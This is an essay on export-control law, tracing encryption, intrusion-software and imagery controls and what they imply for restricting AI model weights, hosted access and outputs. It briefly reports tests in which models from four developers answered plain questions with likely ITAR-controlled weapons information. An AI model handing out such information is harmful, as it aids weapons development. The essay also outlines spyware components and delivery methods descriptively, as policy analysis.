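# What Export Controls on Intrusion Software and Encryption Teach About Restricting AI Model Capabilities

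## How export controls apply to software and to AI models

Export controls are laws that require a government's permission before certain goods, software or know-how go abroad or to a foreign person. They cover weapons and also dual-use items, which have both civilian and military or harmful uses, such as lasers, machine tools, some chemicals and some computer chips. Since the 1990s governments have tried to use these laws to control dangerous capabilities in the form of code. They started with encryption programs, then added tools for breaking into computers and, since 2025, AI models. Training an AI model produces a very large file of numbers, called weights, that lets anyone with enough computing power run the model. Like earlier code, this file costs almost nothing to copy. Unlike most earlier code, it is very expensive to produce, and many developers never release it. Their customers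 send questions over a network to a model that stays on the company's servers.

The main international list of dual-use items comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that adopted its founding document in 1996, two years after the Western allies' Cold War export committee, COCOM, disbanded. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists 42 members, including the United States, Russia, India, Japan and most of Europe. China and Israel are not members. Members agree on changes to the lists at a meeting each December and then put them into national law; the group itself issues no licenses. Decisions require consensus (NTI, *Wassenaar Arrangement*), so one member can block an addition. Russia has blocked additions since its invasion of Ukraine, and a growing number of states have responded by adopting controls outside the group,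 according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). In a related step, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) updated the EU list, partly based on extra commitments that member states had reported to the Commission that May.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs U.S. dual-use controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Most disputes over code have arisen under these rules.

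### One program's path through the system

Suppose an American firm wants to send a customer abroad a program it wrote to run a filament winding machine, which wraps carbon fiber around a form to make strong, light structures. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) covers such machines if they are designed for composite materials and coordinate their movements in three or more axes.

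The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* sets the scope of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The regulations cover everything in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign products that contain or derive from American technology. Being covered does not by itself create a duty to get a license, because under the Bureau's *Part 736* a person may proceed without one unless the regulations require it.

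So the firm looks for its program on the Commerce Control List. The list has ten categories, such as materials, electronics and computers, and each category has five groups, of which D is software and E is technology. Every entry has an Export Control Classification Number that begins with its category and group. 4D004, for instance, covers software in the computer category. A program written to run a listed winding machine belongs in group D of the category that covers the machine. If no entry had fitted, the program would have been classified as EAR99, which covers items that are subject to the regulations but not listed. Most EAR99 items can go to most places without a license.

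Sending the program out of the country by any means, including on a disk or by email, is an export. If the firm shows the program's source code, the version that people write and read, to a Brazilian engineer who is in Ohio on a temporary visa, the regulations also treat this as an export to Brazil, called a deemed export. The deemed export rule applies to source code and technology but not to object code, the compiled version that a machine executes. Whether an export needs a license depends on the destination country and on the entry's reasons for control, such as national security or missile proliferation.

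The firm could have avoided all of this by putting the program on a public website for anyone to download and share. The EAR do not cover "published" software and technology, meaning anything made available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, whether through websites, open libraries or conferences. The Wassenaar lists have a similar exemption for software "in the public domain", and another for retail software that buyers can install without much help. Governments have narrowed these exclusions for particular code that worried them. The Wassenaar retail exemption does not cover information-security software. The United States still controls published encryption software unless its source code meets certain conditions, and it also controls online files that a machine tool or 3D printer can use directly to make a gun.

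Unlike an exclusion, a license exception leaves the item under control but lets exporters ship it on stated conditions without applying for a license each time, for example to US government agencies.

Software that is not on a control list can still need an export license because of who will use it or for what purpose. According to a 2026 SIPRI analysis, these end-use or "catch-all" controls apply to unlisted software and technology intended for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, or for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. EU states also have such controls. Bulgarian law, for example, requires authorization for items not on the common EU list whenever one of four articles of the EU regulation applies (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026).

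BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter. The letter takes effect at once, and Rozenshtein, in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), points out that this lets BIS avoid the delay of public notice and comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the Commerce Department had previously used these letters fairly regularly and in private to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often before it introduced public restrictions.

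The two routes differ in whether other departments vote. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772*, the EAR's glossary, describes an Advisory Committee on Export Policy that decides licensing policy by majority vote. Its members are Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and Justice joins for encryption. The Bureau (BIS) can issue an "is informed" letter without such a vote. S&P Global (2026) reported that when a House committee asked about the June 2026 letter restricting two models of the AI developer Anthropic, the head of BIS replied that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress asked whether a general control on such models would go through both rulemaking and interagency review.

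According to the reference site PolicyRisk, a firm that willfully exports without a required license faces a fine of up to $1 million, and its staff face up to 20 years in prison. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* notes that civil liability is strict, meaning it does not depend on intent, so a company may be liable even if a customer tricked it.

### Software, technology and the two tests

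The winding program was an easy case because someone wrote it for a listed machine. The definitions in Part 772 help explain why an AI model is a hard case. Software is a collection of programs fixed in a tangible medium, and a program is a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute or that can be converted into an executable form. Technology is information necessary for the development, production, use or upkeep of an item. It can take almost any form, from blueprints and formulae to a conversation.

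Model weights do not fit neatly into either category, software or technology. They are not a sequence of instructions in the ordinary sense, since a separate program has to read them and do the arithmetic. To be technology, they must be information necessary for some other item, and it is often unclear what that item would be. The United States classified weights as technology when it created entry 4E091 for them in 2025. The Wassenaar definition of technology lists "models" as an example, alongside plans and diagrams, and SIPRI says this could conceivably include trained AI models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the same word has been in the US definition since at least 1996, so its drafters cannot have had today's systems in mind. The word makes little difference in any case, because it is only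 an example, and a model must still be necessary for some other item.

Technology is controlled only if it is "required" for a listed item. The US definition limits this to the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled performance. In the glossary's example, an entry controls product X if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Technologies A, B and C together let a factory make X at up to 399 MHz, and adding D and E lets it reach 400 MHz. Only D and E are "required", so A, B and C are not controlled, even though the factory also uses them to make the controlled product.

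Software can appear on the list by name and with technical parameters. Otherwise the usual test is whether its makers "specially designed" it for a listed item. The US definition starts broad and then exempts some items. It covers any item whose development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance, and any software for use in or with a listed commodity. One exemption is for general-purpose software, but the maker needs documents from the time of development showing that it had no particular commodity or type of commodity in mind. The glossary uses a garage door opener to illustrate the definition's limits. The opener's signal could in principle set off explosives, but it lacks the range and encoding that real detonation equipment needs, so it is not specially designed for that purpose.

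Suppose that, instead of the winding program, we have a general-purpose language model that can write a good controller for the same machine on request, just as it can write a tax calculator. Its developer had no particular commodity in mind, so the general-purpose release fits it almost word for word. The "required" test does not easily catch it either, because that test applies to a portion of the technology. A neural network has no obvious portion to single out, since largely the same weights produce both the controller and the tax calculator.

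A government could still argue that a broadly capable model is controlled. Under the Wassenaar lists' General Technology Note, "required" technology remains under control even when it also applies to uncontrolled items, so a model's breadth alone does not exempt it. If one model enabled a factory to raise its product's speed from 399 to 400 MHz, the government could say that the model played the same role as technologies D and E. But this argument depends on a specific controlled product that the model helps produce, and it weakens once a second model can do the same job.

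SIPRI proposes to look for signs of purpose at each stage of a model's development. Basic learning algorithms have so many applications that in most cases they would fail the "required" test even when the finished model passes it. Raw training data enables little, but once people have selected, structured and labeled it, the data set reflects what they want the model to do. The trained model reflects that purpose more strongly. An exporter can therefore assess how far a data set or model enables the particular characteristics of a listed item. This is easier when arms producers collect and label their own data or commission a proprietary set, as many do.

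This should work well for something like a classifier that a navy supplier trained on labeled sonar recordings, but much less well for the models that now worry governments most. SIPRI makes an exception for methods that learn from large sets of unlabeled data, and language models get most of their initial training that way. Later training on narrower tasks may leave better evidence of intent, for instance if a developer set out to make a model good at finding software flaws. SIPRI concedes that general off-the-shelf models may still end up in sensitive military systems, and that controls could not cover every transfer of them without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

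Some states also interpret the tests more strictly than others, and states have never codified which military uses of AI are the most sensitive. SIPRI recommends that they publish their interpretations, consider new entries for specific technologies such as facial recognition, and extend end-use controls to more high-risk buyers. End-use controls have the advantage that nobody needs to classify the model, but the exporter must be able to find out what the buyer intends. That is realistic for a defense contractor with ten customers but not for a company with millions.

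### Transfers that nobody sees

A winding machine leaves the country through a port, with a bill of lading, and the exporter files the shipment's details electronically with customs. A program or a set of model weights usually leaves over a network, without passing a customs officer. A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) rewrote the definitions of "export" and "release", partly to clarify how controls apply to electronic transmissions. SIPRI notes that, without a customs checkpoint, enforcement has to rely on investigation, such as specialized audits that use digital forensics, and on exporters' own compliance programs. Some companies and researchers, however, do not realize that they are exporters.

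A missed transfer is more serious for software than for hardware because software can be copied. Each additional machine sent to a forbidden buyer has to get past customs, but a copied program works as well as the original, and its new holder can copy it again for almost nothing. One leak can therefore undo years of license denials. The same is true of leaked model weights.

When a model stays on its developer's servers, the user receives answers but no copy of the model. The developer can log every request, but a foreign user's prompts leave little evidence outside the company for an investigator to find. Just Security adds that users can hide both their identity and location.

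### Weights, access and outputs

"Restricting a model" can therefore mean restricting its weights, hosted access to it, or particular outputs. A rule that restricts one may not restrict the others.

Rozenshtein calls model weights the cleanest fit for export control law because they are a definite thing that can cross a border, but shows that controlling them would do little about a hosted model. The weights never leave the company, so ordinary users abroad would notice no change. The control would affect the developer's own foreign employees, through the deemed export rule, and they may include researchers the company needs to fix the problem that worries the government.

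Export controls fit hosted access less well. Under BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, using cloud software remotely is not an export, provided that no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown says the industry has relied widely on these opinions. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought BIS lacked it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues from the text of the rules that a "release" must reveal technology or source code, while a person who types a prompt sees neither the weights nor the architecture. The best counterargument is that someone can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, by training a second model on a great many of its answers, a technique called distillation.

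Outputs are the text or code that a model returns to a user. The legal case for controlling some of them is the simplest. Technology means information necessary for a controlled item, and the definition does not depend on whether a person or a machine wrote it. In tests described by Just Security, the Law Reform Institute asked plain questions of models from four leading US developers, without trying to get around their safeguards. Every model produced information in at least one weapons category that would likely fall under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department's rules for military items. The testers did not check the answers by building anything from them, so it remains unclear how useful the information would be.

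Much of what a model returns repeats public sources and so would count as published. But a model can also combine scattered facts into guidance that has never been published, and a private reply to one user is not a publication. The practical difficulty of complying is more serious. Just Security argues that the exporter is most plausibly the company that runs the model. That company would have to classify each answer, which can take an expert hours, without being able to verify the recipient's nationality. The same answer might need no license for a Canadian in Canada but be illegal to send to a Russian in Russia. Refusing every doubtful question would avoid violations but severely limit the model's use for legitimate research and engineering.

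The United States and its partners restricted exports of strong encryption through the 1990s. In December 2013, the Wassenaar members added control-list entries related to intrusion software, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). The United States added an entry for model weights in January 2025, but the Commerce Department announced that May that it would rescind the rule that created the entry. The department first applied export controls to hosted models on June 12, 2026, and withdrew them on June 30, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

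## Defining hacking tools by what they do: the 2013 intrusion software entry

After the Arab uprisings of 2011, archives from the fallen governments showed that Western companies had supplied them with censorship and surveillance technology. Gamma, a British-German company, sold the spyware FinFisher, and the Italian firm Hacking Team sold a rival product, Remote Control System (RCS). According to the Carnegie Endowment (2016), the Ethiopian government used Gamma's technology to spy on a man in Maryland. Citizen Lab, a research center at the University of Toronto, discovered this before the US government did. *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce* (Anderson, 2015) lists Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Uzbekistan among Hacking Team's customers, along with Russia and Sudan, which were under sanctions. The researcher Collin Anderson submitted these comments jointly with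 Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and three other groups.

Critics singled out France and Britain for allowing such exports, some of which the two countries' existing rules did not cover. Britain had controlled at least one spyware product, but only because it contained encryption. Each government submitted a proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement, and in December 2013 the members adopted two new controls. One covers systems that monitor the internet traffic of large populations, and the other concerns intrusion software, which breaks into a particular phone or computer.

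Products like FinFisher have several parts, which Anderson described from leaked catalogues and manuals in *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, a March 2015 paper for the digital rights group Access. A program called an agent runs on the target's device, hides from antivirus software and records what the person does. The customer directs it from a console, while a central server collects the data and relay servers disguise where the data goes. Other tools get the agent onto the device. Gamma's FinFly ISP sat inside an internet provider and inserted the agent into ordinary files as people downloaded them. In Turkmenistan it gave the authorities access to all the country's international internet traffic. Another tool built fake websites, such as a copy of YouTube that offered a false plugin update.

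Customers could not easily run such a system alone. A 2010 contract for Oman included 45 billable days of network analysis, installation and training, plus a year of updates. Anderson thought this would help enforcement, because a seller that stays in touch with its customer can notice when the system moves or changes hands.

### The definition and the entries built on it

The Wassenaar members wrote a general definition of intrusion software rather than naming these products. The definition has two parts, and a program must meet both.

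The first part of the definition requires that a program be designed or modified either to avoid detection by "monitoring tools", such as antivirus products and firewalls, or to defeat "protective countermeasures". The notes to the definition give three examples of countermeasures. Data execution prevention stops a computer from running stored data as code. Address space layout randomization shuffles the positions of a program's parts in memory so that an attacker cannot predict them. Sandboxing confines a program so that it cannot reach the rest of the device.

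Under the second part of the definition, the software must either extract or modify data on the device, or change a program's "standard execution path" so that the program runs instructions from outside. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) distinguishes between an exploit, which uses a flaw to get into a system, and malware, which the attacker installs once inside. Making or spreading malware is already a crime in many countries, while few laws deal with flaws and exploits. The definition puts exploits and malware under one name, because spyware extracts data and most exploits change the execution path.

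The notes also exclude from the definition of intrusion software debuggers, reverse engineering tools, copy protection, programs that owners install to track lost devices, and hypervisors, which let one machine run several operating systems.

The control list covers equipment, software and technology related to intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. In the US numbering, 4A005 covers equipment and 4D004 covers software "specially designed" or modified to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software. 4E001.c covers technology for developing intrusion software. Related entries cover the software and technology used to make the controlled products.

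In *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security ...*, Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) give the apparent reason for this indirect approach. Researchers who study malware have to send each other samples, and controlling the malware itself would have made that an export requiring a license. Anyone who crossed a border with an infected phone would also have become an exporter.

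### Three cases

The first case is a spyware firm that wants to sell a foreign police force the server that collects data from infected phones. The agent on the phones hides from antivirus software and extracts data, so it is intrusion software. The server's only purpose is to communicate with the agent, so 4D004 covers it, or 4A005 if the firm delivers it as a machine. The Wassenaar exemption for retail software does not apply, because the firm sells only to governments and has to help them install the product. The firm therefore needs a license for the server but not for the agent, although FinFisher charged at least €1,170 for each device a customer targeted. This gap does little harm, since the agent is of little use without the server.

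Penetration-testing frameworks are harder to classify. Companies hire testers to break into their networks, and the testers use a framework to store and launch exploits and then control the machines they have entered. Many of those exploits meet the definition of intrusion software because they defeat a protective countermeasure. The framework delivers them and communicates with them, as the spyware firm's products do. The well-known framework Metasploit is not controlled because its code is public. A commercial framework can qualify for the retail exemption if anyone can buy it and install it without much help. But as Anderson notes, sellers may restrict such tools to security professionals to limit misuse. A seller that did so could lose the exemption, while a less careful competitor kept it.

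Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a Japanese company's router and emails the company a working exploit, because without one the company may not believe her. As Sergey Bratus, a security researcher at Dartmouth College, said in Engadget's *Weaponizing code* (2015), "Exploits are proofs of vulnerabilities." She also explains how the exploit gets past the router's protections. The exploit is probably intrusion software, which is not on the list, so she can send it freely. But 4E001.c may control her explanation as technology for developing intrusion software, and the exemption for public information does not apply to a private email. She could avoid the problem by posting everything online, but then attackers would learn of the flaw at the same time as the company.

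Some researchers were cautious even where the exemption for public information might have protected them. The blog RCE Security described a student who held back details of his dissertation because he could not tell what the definition covered. His case shows that an unclear control can discourage work its drafters never meant to restrict, though one case does not show how common this was.

### How broad was the text?

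Bratus and colleagues argued that the definition covered basic software engineering techniques. Their examples included Detours, a Microsoft library that intercepts a running program and changes what it does. Developers use it to monitor programs and install security fixes without stopping them. Another was BlackICE, the first personal firewall for Windows, which installed itself by modifying the operating system's execution path.

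These examples are weaker than they look. Both programs change an execution path, but the definition also requires software to be designed to evade monitoring tools or defeat countermeasures. Anderson put BlackICE and antivirus products outside the definition. Bratus (2015) replied in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* that this requirement does little to narrow the definition in practice. Exploits that cannot get past modern protections no longer work, so defenders have little reason to study them. Defenders also have to defeat protections themselves, for example when ransomware uses them to prevent the recovery of an infected computer.

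Automatic exploit generation is a much better example for the critics. Such a program searches other software for flaws and writes working exploits for them, so developers can decide which flaws to fix first. The exploits are often intrusion software, and the program exists to generate them, so it fits 4D004 almost exactly. Bratus and colleagues called automatic exploit generation the most promising approach to analyzing flaws. The two-step structure added to the problem because it left malware samples off the list but controlled the tools that produce exploits, which researchers also need to exchange.

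Bratus also argued that the definition failed at its main aim of describing a technical capability without reference to anyone's intentions. Nothing in a program's code marks one execution path as "standard". The word can only mean the path the developers intended, and in general there is no technical way to recover their intentions from the code. Counting how often a path runs does not identify the standard one, because programs need to handle rare events and often retain old features that almost nobody uses. Attackers have exploited some of these features decades after programmers added them. By this reading, intrusion software is anything that makes a program do what its programmers did not intend, a description that also covers most of the fixes defenders apply.

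Bratus and colleagues proposed to control "exfiltration software" instead. They defined it as software designed to send out data it did not create, unless the data's creator or the device's user or administrator has given informed permission. This would have put the spyware agent on the list and left exploits off. An official could also check whether a product asks for permission, which is easier than deciding what another company's programmers intended. However, the definition would not cover a program that wipes a computer without sending anything out.

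Defenders of the entry thought critics were reading it too broadly. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* reported that officials who had helped draft the entry never intended it to cover legitimate research tools. Anderson, who made the fullest case, pointed out that "specially designed" excludes products that merely happen to be useful for intrusion, and that the exemptions protect public and retail software. In his view, the entry also did not cover exploits or the trade in them, because an exploit is neither the system that administers spyware nor the mechanism that delivers it. He went through the FinFisher and Hacking Team catalogues to show that the entry covered their servers, consoles and infection tools.

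Anderson was right that the entry caught its intended targets, but he was less convincing on what it left out. He distinguished spyware from testing tools by their customers, price, advertising and dependence on the seller, and by whether they had any legitimate use in improving security. The entry's text includes none of these criteria, apart from what the retail exemption captures. He accepted that reading the entry to cover standalone exploits would "stifle computer security research", and he urged governments not to read it that way. Just Security accepted the drafters' stated intent but doubted that the words achieved it. It asked whether the controlled item was the single line of code that installs FinFisher, and how that line differed from one that installs any other program.

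### The American proposal of May 2015

Two months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule that adopted the reading Anderson had warned against. BIS stated that the rule covered penetration-testing products and that technology for developing intrusion software included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". The Boston researcher's email would probably have needed a license. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) reports that BIS said potentially any exploit would need a license if it was sent abroad or shared with a foreign national inside the United States.

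The rule would have required a license for every destination except Canada. The only remaining license exception would have been narrow, mainly for exports to US government agencies or on their behalf. The rule would also have removed the exception for mass-market software, to match BIS's treatment of encryption. BIS would have looked favorably on applications to export to most American companies and their subsidiaries, contractual partners in certain allied countries, and the governments of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It would have judged other applications case by case, with attention to human rights.

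A presumption of denial also applied to any product that could "have or support" rootkits or zero-day exploits. A rootkit is software that hides an intruder's presence on a machine, and a zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it. Applicants had to explain how their product ruled out both, and BIS could ask for parts of the source code. A testing framework can hardly meet this condition, because its users load exploits into it and it can run one for an unknown flaw as easily as one for a flaw fixed years ago.

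BIS acknowledged that it did not know how the rule would affect businesses. It expected to soften the effect by issuing broad licenses for certain users and destinations. Because the rule concerned military and foreign affairs, the law did not require BIS to ask for public comment, but it did anyway.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received almost 300 comments on its proposed rule, according to its *Information Security Controls* (2021). The main objections were that the entries were too broad and did not accurately describe their targets, that the licensing burden would fall on legitimate transactions that improve security, and that the control on technology for developing intrusion software could cripple research. The security companies Symantec and FireEye argued that the definition covered ordinary defensive products that hook into a system to change its code. BIS had published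 a long list of answers to common questions, but Bratus (2015) commented that these did not make the text any narrower or less ambiguous.

Some objections came from groups that had supported controls on spyware. In their joint submission, Anderson and the human rights groups still favored controls, but they pointed out that the American version went further than the Wassenaar text by dropping the mass-market exemption. Many of the products came from companies outside the United States, so an extra American restriction would burden American firms without doing much for human rights. The groups and Anderson asked BIS to restore the exemption and to issue broad permissions for testing tools that went to non-government users. They also proposed controlling technology for developing intrusion software only when it went to governments or was for military or police use. These changes would have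 made the controls depend more on the recipient than on what the software did.

In September 2015 the law firm DWT's *Pardon the "Intrusion"* (2015) told exporters to prepare comments on a second proposal, but BIS never issued one. It decided that amending its own rule would not solve the problem, and the United States went back to the other Wassenaar members. In March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote that the government would try to remove the controls altogether. That December the American delegation, which now included technical experts from the security industry, failed to persuade the other 40 members even to narrow them. Wassenaar works by consensus, so a single state can block the correction of a faulty entry as well as the addition of a new one. By then the EU had put the 2013 text on its own control list.

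### What the 2017 revision changed

The members agreed on a revision in December 2017, four years after adopting the original. The first change was to the hardware and software entries, which had covered products for the "operation" of intrusion software or "communication with" it. The new text replaces those two terms with "command and control" and keeps "generation" and "delivery". This helps defenders, who may need to communicate with live malware to study it.

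The members also added a note that excludes technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", whether the technology is for developing intrusion software or for the products that control or deliver it. Another new note excludes software that only provides basic updates and upgrades. Hinck reports that the members added that governments may still check whether someone relying on the disclosure and incident exclusions is complying with the controls.

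The revision did not change the definition of intrusion software. The spyware firm still needs a license for its server because the server provides command and control. The Boston researcher can now send her explanation to the router company without a license because she is disclosing a vulnerability. The revision helps the penetration-testing framework and automatic exploit generators much less, because they still deliver or generate exploits. Hinck thought it unclear how the new text would protect legitimate tools unrelated to disclosure or incident response. The United States added the revised entries to its own rules only in October 2021, along with a broad license exception.

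The change that helped researchers most made the rule depend on why people exchange information, rather than on what the information could do. This was a retreat from the original approach of judging software by its function alone, and it worked because reporting a flaw to the company that can fix it has a recognizable purpose.

### A narrow entry: the 2020 control on imagery software

In January 2020 BIS took nearly the opposite approach with software for analyzing satellite and aerial images. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) covered only software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI model often used for recognizing images, to analyze such imagery. The software also had to have all four of the following features:

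- a graphical interface in which the user marks objects, such as vehicles or houses, to collect examples that do and do not show the object of interest;
- a step that evens out differences of scale, color and rotation among the examples that show it;
- a step that trains the network on the examples; and
- a step in which the trained network finds the object in new images by matching rotational patterns.

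The control required a license for exports to every country except Canada, with an exception only for the US government. In that respect it was as strict as the 2015 proposal. But a company could tell fairly easily whether its product was covered. The control did not apply to general image-recognition tools or to a trained network by itself, since such a network has no interface for marking examples.

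The same precision made the control easy to avoid. A developer could fall outside it by using a different type of neural network, or by having users enter coordinates instead of marking objects on a screen. An entry that describes one way to build a product also goes out of date when engineers find a better way.

BIS had placed the software in a temporary category that lasts one year unless extended, and the United States planned to propose a matching control to the Wassenaar Arrangement. Braverman and Wong (2020), in *U.S. Adopts Strict Controls for Export of Certain Geo-Spatial Imagery Software Technology*, explained that the temporary status could last at most three years. If Wassenaar had not adopted the control by then, the software would become EAR99, the category for unlisted items. BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) extended the control a second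 time, through January 5, 2023, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A table that BIS still displayed in May 2024 lists January 6, 2023, as the date the software becomes EAR99. Unless BIS had moved the software to a permanent entry, the control lapsed after three years.

The other surveillance control of 2013, on systems that monitor internet traffic, also covered only products that perform every function on a list. BIS included it in the 2015 proposal too, but received far fewer comments on it than on the intrusion software entry. This suggests that industry objected less to controls on surveillance tools than to a definition that left companies unsure whether their own products were covered.

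### An entry for models that find and exploit flaws

A government that wants to control AI models that can find and exploit software flaws might follow the 2013 wording and restrict "model weights specially designed or modified to find flaws in software and to write code that exploits them."

This draft would miss most of the models they are worried about. A general model can learn to find flaws in software while learning to read and write code. Its developer designed it for neither attack nor defense, so "specially designed" would probably not cover it. The draft would catch a model that a security company had trained to find flaws in its customers' software, even if that model was weaker than the general models outside the control. Developers would also have a reason to avoid specialized security training, or at least not to document it.

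Officials could replace "specially designed to" with "capable of". The entry would then cover general models, but it would repeat the 2013 mistake of treating a technique as evidence of bad intent. Programmers have to find a flaw before they can fix it, and they often have to write an exploit to show that the flaw is real and that the repair worked. A model without these abilities would be much less useful to defenders. "Capable of" also sets no minimum level of skill, and many models that can exploit a simple flaw in a classroom exercise can't break into a well-protected browser.

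An exclusion for defensive work, like the one from 2017, would solve only part of the problem. It could apply to a model's answers, because the exchange resembles vulnerability disclosure when a company submits its own code and the model describes a flaw in it. But the provider would have to know whether the user owned the code or had permission to test it, and the code might not reveal this. The exclusion is much harder to apply to weights, because whoever receives them can use them for both defense and attack, whereas an email to a router company has one recipient and one purpose.

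The officials might also copy the two-step structure and control the tools around the model. To find many flaws, a user typically connects a model to a program that feeds it code, runs the exploits it writes and reports which ones work. 4D004 might already cover such a program if someone built it to produce exploits and sold it privately, because the entry still includes software specially designed for the "generation" of intrusion software. This structure worked well for spyware because the agent was of little use without the seller's server and support. With AI models, the most valuable part is the model. A capable team could write the surrounding program on its own, so a control on that program would restrict the part that is easier to replace.

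A list of features like the one in the imagery control would at least be clear. It might cover weights trained on a collection of working exploits and packaged with tools for scanning and attacking remote machines. It would not affect defenders who used general models, or attackers who used them and wrote their own tools.

Bratus's point about intentions is a problem for all of these drafts, because whether a model has found a flaw depends on what the developers intended the software to do. Officials could avoid much of this difficulty by testing models on flaws that developers have already acknowledged and fixed. Such a test could not distinguish models meant for attack from those meant for defense, but it could measure how good a model was at both. Anderson observed that most of the other entries in the Wassenaar computer category rely on performance measurements. An entry that set a minimum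 score would therefore be a more familiar kind of control than the 2013 entry.

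## Defining capability by a number: key lengths and training compute

If a rule sets a numerical threshold, officials don't have to describe techniques or guess at intentions. An exporter can measure its product and compare the result with the threshold to see whether it needs a license. US encryption controls used key length this way for most of the 1990s. The first control on AI models, in January 2025, used the number of arithmetic operations that went into training. Officials were worried that a foreign army could hide its messages or that a model could help someone build a weapon, and they chose numbers they hoped would track those dangers.

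### Key lengths from 1992 to 2000

An encryption program scrambles a message with a secret number called a key. Someone who intercepts the message can try one key after another until readable text appears. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has 2^40 possibilities, about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key has 65,536 (2^16) times as many. This comparison assumes the program has no flaw that lets an attacker skip most of the keys.

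Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, compare controlling encryption by key length to sorting guns by caliber. Small arms have civilian uses and artillery does not, so a caliber limit separates them fairly well. Encryption has no such dividing point, because a system strong enough to protect a billion-dollar bank transfer is also strong enough to protect a top-secret message.

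After the Second World War, the United States treated all encryption as a munition, and exporters needed a separate license for each customer. In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security agreed on faster approval for products that used either of two RSA algorithms with keys of up to 40 bits. This limit probably satisfied neither side. A personal computer could break a 40-bit message in about a month, which is too little protection for product plans or personnel files. The NSA had reason to dislike even weak encryption if enough people used it, because its equipment had to select messages for recording within a fraction of a second and could not do so before decrypting them.

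In late 1996 the government offered to let companies export products with 56-bit keys during 1997 and 1998 if they promised to develop systems that would let the authorities recover keys. It dropped that condition in September 1998 and freed most products with keys of up to 56 bits. Later that year the Wassenaar members agreed not to control mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits.

Meanwhile, researchers and volunteers were breaking keys in public to show how weak the permitted lengths were.

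| Date | Key | Who broke it | Time | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40-bit, in Netscape's export browser | Damien Doligez, a French researcher | 8 days | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers |
| January 1997 | 40-bit, in a contest run by RSA | Ian Goldberg, a Berkeley student | 3.5 hours | About 250 workstations |
| June 1997 | 56-bit | DESCHALL, a volunteer project | About 3 months | Thousands of computers connected over the internet |
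| July 1998 | 56-bit | Electronic Frontier Foundation | 56 hours | One purpose-built machine costing under $250,000 |
| January 1999 | 56-bit | The same machine with distributed.net volunteers | 22 hours | The machine and nearly 100,000 computers |

At the speed of the 1992 personal computer, a 56-bit key would have taken 65,536 months, or almost 5,500 years, to crack. But that figure was for an attacker with one ordinary computer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine had more than 1,800 custom chips and tried about 90 billion keys a second. It could have tried every 56-bit key in about nine days, and it found the right one after trying roughly a quarter of them. It could have tried every 40-bit key in 12 seconds. The government freed 56-bit products for export two months after this demonstration.

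In January 1996 seven cryptographers, including Diffie, had warned that this would happen. Their paper, *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, recommended at least 75 bits for new systems and 90 bits for information that had to stay secret for twenty years. By 1998 many customers wanted 128 bits. Longer keys added almost nothing to the cost of building or running a system, so buyers saw no reason to accept shorter ones. The foundation's machine would have needed more than 10^20 years to try every 128-bit key.

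On January 14, 2000, the government stopped using key length as a main test. The new rules depended mostly on whether a product was sold at retail, whether the customer was a government, and whether the source code was available. In effect, officials again considered who would use the product and how they would get it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule that created the AI entry, also reprinted the entry for encryption products, which still begins above 56 bits for ordinary keys and above 512 bits for RSA keys. Nearly all modern encryption exceeds both thresholds, so they now do little to separate sensitive products from harmless ones. That separation depends mostly on the exceptions for retail and other products.

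### Export-grade encryption after the controls

The limits also left weak encryption in products that people kept using. Web browsers and servers agree on an encryption method at the start of each connection. In the 1990s, designers included "export-grade" methods so that an American product and its weaker foreign version could still communicate. After 2000, companies no longer needed these methods, but many servers still accepted them.

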